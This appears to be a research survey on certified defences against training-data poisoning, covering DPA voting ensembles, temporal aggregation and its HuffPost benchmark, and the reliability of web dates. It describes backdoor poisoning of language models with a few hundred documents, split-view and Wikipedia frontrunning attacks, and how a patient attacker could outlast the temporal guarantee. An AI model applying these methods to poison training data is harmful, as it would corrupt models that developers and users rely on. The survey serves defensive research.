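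This seems to contradict a limit of N/n, which grows with the size of the training set. However, the conjecture limits only what the *best possible* defence can tolerate, and far fewer than N/n samples may defeat a poor one. Souly and colleagues attacked ordinary training with no defence at all. If n stays fixed while N grows twentyfold, the conjectured limit also grows twentyfold, but the tolerance of ordinary training stays where it was, somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. More data would then widen the gap between what a defender could achieve and what ordinary training delivers. (This is a loose comparison, because the conjecture is about classification and n has no clear meaning for open-ended text.)

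The number probably stays constant because the trigger phrase doesn't occur in the clean data, so adding more clean text gives the model no examples that contradict the poisoned ones. This may not hold for every kind of model. In Wang and Feizi's image experiments, 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million gave the conspicuous trigger a 70% success rate against one network. When they split 128 poisoned images among 16 models, each model had only about eight, but also far fewer clean images, and the trigger worked 84% of the time. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed in width, but it suggests that clean images made the poison less effective.

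If corrupting a language model takes 100 to 250 poisoned documents regardless of how much text it trains on, having several models vote should help. An attacker facing 16 models trained on separate parts of the text would have to corrupt about half of them, which would take roughly 800 to 2,000 documents. But the models would be much weaker, and the defender would need some way for them to vote on free text.

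Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

For simpler models, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned sample is enough to plant a backdoor under certain conditions, even if the attacker hasn't seen the training data and knows only general facts about the data and the training method. They did not study whether a filter would catch the sample. The theorem again applies to training that, unlike DPA, does not limit the influence of one sample.

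### Certification in 2025 and 2026

The conjecture has little bearing on most recent work on certificates. Some of this work aims to certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the model's trained parameters under any permitted change to the data. If every model in that range gives the same prediction, the prediction is certified. The ranges can be so wide that the method certifies little or nothing. Sosnin and colleagues regard the method as complementary to voting, and it could in principle certify a base model in an ensemble against more than one poisoned sample.

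The exact lethal dose for one training procedure can be computed when the model is very small. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They solved it for small linear models, with the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. A direct comparison with N/n would need such exact values, although the conjecture concerns the best of all training procedures. The method will be hard to scale. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact robustness is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. The paper gives upper and lower bounds instead, and gets the lower bound by partitioning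 the data.

Other researchers keep the vote but assume a weaker attacker. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a random sample of the data with random noise added. This gives larger certificates if the attacker can alter each image only slightly. On MNIST the advantage was substantial at their smallest limit on the change to each image, but nearly vanished when they doubled that limit. In the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, they certified more than 45% of test images against backdoors with 2% of the training data poisoned. The method takes a lot of computation, since they trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

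The conjecture seems to have had little influence on this work. Rose and Oprea and both groups led by Sosnin discuss voting defences in their reviews of earlier research, but don't mention the conjecture there. They had no particular need to, because each either certifies one given training procedure or limits what the attacker can do to a sample, and the conjecture addresses neither case.

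## Temporal robustness: limiting attacks by time instead of number

DPA certifies predictions against a limited number of poisoned samples, and an attacker on the open web may be able to add far more. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images on the web. That is about 40,000 images, and replacing them all would count as 80,000 changes, because each replacement counts as two. DPA would need at least 160,000 models to certify a prediction against that many changes, even if all the models agreed.

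Wang and Feizi start their 2023 paper from this problem. They cite the Lethal Dose Conjecture as theoretical support for the view that a defence can only ever tolerate a few poisoned samples. The conjecture is shakier than they assumed, but existing defences certify robustness to so few poisoned samples that the problem is clear without it. Their alternative uses the dates that often come with data.

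### Earliness and duration

Divide time into periods, such as months, and number them. Wang and Feizi's two measures of an attack, *earliness* and *duration*, are then:

earliness = (last month of data collection) − (month of the first poisoned sample) + 1

duration = (month of the last poisoned sample) − (month of the first poisoned sample) + 1

The "+ 1" is there because both end months count. Suppose a system collects data until December, and an attacker's first poisoned post dates from August and his last from October. The attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. Neither value depends on how many posts he poisoned or whether he poisoned any in September.

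If the same system retrains the following March, the attack's earliness will have grown to eight months, but its duration will still be three months. A guarantee that depends on earliness will therefore stop covering the attack as time passes, but one that depends on duration will not.

Both measures rest on the assumption that attackers cannot directly set a sample's date. An attacker who starts in August can add anything he likes from August onwards, but he can't slip a sample into July. He can still influence dates indirectly. For example, he might block a clean sample in August and re-insert it in October, so that it carries the later date. This amounts to removing one sample in August and adding another in October, so the attack still begins in August. (For the guarantees below to hold, a removed sample has to count as poisoned under the date it would have had.)

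### A vote among monthly models

Wang and Feizi's defence, *temporal aggregation*, works much like DPA but divides the data by date. At the end of each month, the defender trains a model on the latest w months of data. The k newest models then vote on how to classify each input. As with DPA, training has to be repeatable.

For any w, an attack with an earliness of τ months can affect at most τ models. All its poisoned samples date from the last τ months, so any model the defender finished before that period was trained on clean data.

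An attack with a duration of τ months can affect at most τ + w − 1 models. These range from the model finished in the attack's first month to the model whose training data begin in the attack's last month. The defender finishes that last model w − 1 months after the attack ends. With w = 12, an attack from August to October can affect the 14 models finished from that August through September of the following year.

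The rest of the argument is the same as for DPA, since each affected model can change one vote. Suppose that k = 24 and all 24 models agree. The prediction survives 12 changed votes if the winning class also wins ties, and 11 if it doesn't. The limits are then:

| Months of data per model (w) | Longest certified earliness | Longest certified duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 or 12 months | 11 or 12 months |
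| 12 | 11 or 12 months | 0 or 1 month |

Training each model on a year of data therefore removes almost all the protection against short attacks that happened long ago, because a single poisoned month contaminates 12 models. To tolerate a six-month attack with w = 12, the defender would need 34 or 35 models that all agree, and the oldest model would use data from almost four years ago.

When the models disagree, it matters which of them the attacker can reach. Suppose the 17 oldest models label a headline "politics" and the seven newest label it "world news". By vote totals alone, "politics" survives at most five changed votes. But an attack that began seven months ago can reach only the seven newest models, which already vote against "politics", so it gains nothing. Taking into account which models an attack can reach extends the limit on earliness to 11 or 12 months. The limit on duration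 stays at four or five, because a short attack could have reached the older models.

With w = 1, temporal aggregation is DPA with the data partitioned by month instead of by hash, using only the last k months. Each sample affects only one model, so the defender also gets DPA's usual certificate against a small number of poisoned samples, whatever their dates.

Wang and Feizi argue that a system that retrains regularly can maintain 24 models by keeping its old ones and training only one new model each month. With w = 1, it trains on each month of data only once, which takes less computation than repeatedly retraining on the whole history. As with DPA, the extra computation comes at prediction.

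Wang and Feizi also point out that a defender can combine limits on time with limits on number. For example, the defender could split each month's data into five parts, train a model on each, and let all 120 models from the last two years vote. A unanimous prediction would then survive either about a year of unlimited poison or about 60 poisoned samples spread over any dates. The drawback is that each model would learn from only a fifth of a month's data.

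### The HuffPost benchmark

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months. The task is to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. The benchmark imitates a system that retrains every month and then classifies the headlines that arrive next. The baseline classifier got 54.09% of the 91,329 test headlines right.

With w = 1 and k = 24, temporal aggregation certified a sizable share of predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the prediction, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months, even if the attacker replaced every headline in the affected months. The earliness results are close to the maximum, since even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 12 months. The duration results are presumably lower because an attack of limited duration can target the stretch of models where it does the most damage. If only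 the vote totals mattered, the two limits would be equal when w = 1.

Using only recent data lowers accuracy in some categories and raises it in others. Older headlines gave the classifier more examples, which helped in categories whose content had stayed roughly the same. They hurt in categories where the news had changed, since a name or phrase that once indicated one category might now indicate another. A defender therefore can't choose one w that suits every category. In a field that changes slowly, discarding old data would remove useful examples without improving accuracy in return.

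These results come from one data set and a favourable setting. A month averages about 2,700 headlines, or 66 per category, which was enough for the benchmark's simple classifier trained on fixed text features. A large network trained from scratch would probably need many months of data, and raising w quickly destroys the guarantee on duration. Fixed features also leave a gap in the certificate, because if they come from a pretrained network, poison in that network's training data could affect all 24 models at once, and their vote would offer no protection.

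HuffPost is also a single publisher that dates its own articles. Dates on the wider web are much less dependable.

### Can the dates be trusted?

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which examines a collection of web text called C4, warns that it is often impossible to find out when a web document was written. It instead uses the date the Internet Archive first indexed each address. The Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses, sometimes many months after the page appeared.

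The date a crawler collected a page isn't a good guide to the page's age either. According to *Dated Data* (2024), a 2023 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains many copies of old versions of Wikipedia articles, going back to 2016.

Temporal aggregation, however, doesn't need a page's true age, only a date that an attacker can't move backwards. The collector's own record of when it saved the page meets that requirement. If an old, clean page gets a late date, the guarantee still holds, although the page may make a "recent" model less up to date.

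The date printed on a page is riskier to rely on, because whoever controls the page can usually change it. Even without an attacker, such dates contain errors. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of 19 days of missing records in a global news database, took publication times from the pages. For 2.9% of the records, an archive had captured the page *before* its stated publication time, possibly because of extraction errors or later changes to the page.

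An attacker can also change an image without changing its date. Many image collections, including LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user has to download the pictures. If a domain has expired since the list came out, someone else can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* and describe it as retroactive. A picture listed in 2021 and swapped in 2023 would still carry its 2021 date, so the attack could reach models that the defender believed were safe.

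Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains had hosted 6.5% of the images in a 2010 collection of celebrity faces and 0.7% of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. One collection was vulnerable on the day of its release, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then. Carlini and colleagues checked two of the collections for signs that anyone had exploited this weakness and found none.

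The defender could date each picture by when he downloaded it. That would be safe, but a collection downloaded in one go would have only one date, so there would be no separate periods on which to train the voting models. Alternatively, the list's publisher could include a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten collections they studied adopted such hashes. But checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files.

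### Short attacks and patient attackers

Temporal aggregation is best suited to defending against attacks like *frontrunning*, the other attack Carlini and colleagues describe. Many language data sets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that an attacker could have got malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They expected bans and editing limits to prevent anyone from reaching that figure.

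This attack would be enormous by number but very short by time, and Wikipedia records when each edit took place. With w = 1, the attack should reach only one or two monthly models. However, a malicious edit replaces an older version of the article. If the defender keeps only the latest snapshot and dates each article by its last edit, the attack removes articles from many earlier months as well as adding poisoned ones to the newest. To benefit from the guarantee, the defender has to keep the earlier snapshots or the models trained on them.

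Carlini and colleagues suggest a simpler use of time, holding each snapshot back while trusted editors undo bad changes. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. This only works if somebody notices the change, and they concede that an attacker's edits might look valid to human readers. Temporal aggregation works without anyone identifying the poisoned samples, but only if the attack is recent or short.

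The guarantee's main weakness is that it no longer applies if a patient attacker posts a little each month for over a year. He doesn't need to post much, because a model trained on one month of data has fewer clean examples to outweigh the poison. He still has to corrupt about half of the models, but waiting is easy for someone who plans ahead, and an attacker who knows how the defence works knows how long to wait. The limit on time is most useful where something else tends to cut attacks short, such as moderators who close suspicious accounts within a few months.

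### Attackers who adapt

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), by Bose, Lessard, Fazel and Dvijotham, studies an attacker who never has to stop. A model updates its parameters after every new sample, and each sample has a fixed probability, such as 2%, of coming from the attacker. He uses the model's current state to choose his next sample, which must stay within set bounds. The aim is to limit how much he can raise the model's long-run average loss (a measure of its error).

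Calculating the attacker's best strategy is usually impossible, so Bose and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the long-run average loss. They assign a score to every possible state of the model. For each state and each sample the attacker could send, they add the current loss to the expected change in the score at the next step. The largest such total is an upper bound because the changes in score cancel out over time. Any scoring rule gives a valid bound, so they search for one that makes the bound small.

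They managed this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In tests on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the bound. ServiceNow's blog post about the work, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, mentions uses such as fraud detection and reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The paper tests a linear reward model and leaves deep networks to future work.

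Bose and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a limited share of the data but can continue forever, and their guarantee covers average loss. Wang and Feizi limit how long the attacker can act instead of how much data he can submit, and their guarantee covers individual predictions.

Temporal aggregation's guarantee holds even if the attacker studies each new model before choosing the next month's poison. Its proof compares the clean data with any poisoned version that differs only in the permitted months, however the attacker arrived at it. Bose and colleagues call the temporal paper the closest setting to their own, but they understate its guarantee when they say that its attacker poisons the data in one shot and so cannot adapt.

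The exception is a system whose honest users react to the model, for instance by rating its answers. Poison added in August could change the feedback that honest users give in November, so the attack would still affect new data after the attacker had stopped. Bose and colleagues' certificate doesn't cover this either, because it assumes that honest data always come from the same distribution.

### Reception

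Few researchers besides Bose and colleagues have taken up the temporal model. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) cites it in half a sentence as an example of different assumptions about the attacker. Wang and Feizi mentioned temporal aggregation in one sentence of their June 2023 study of aggregation defences and ran the experiments on DPA. No later paper seems to have reused the HuffPost benchmark, tried the defence on a second data set or improved its certificates.
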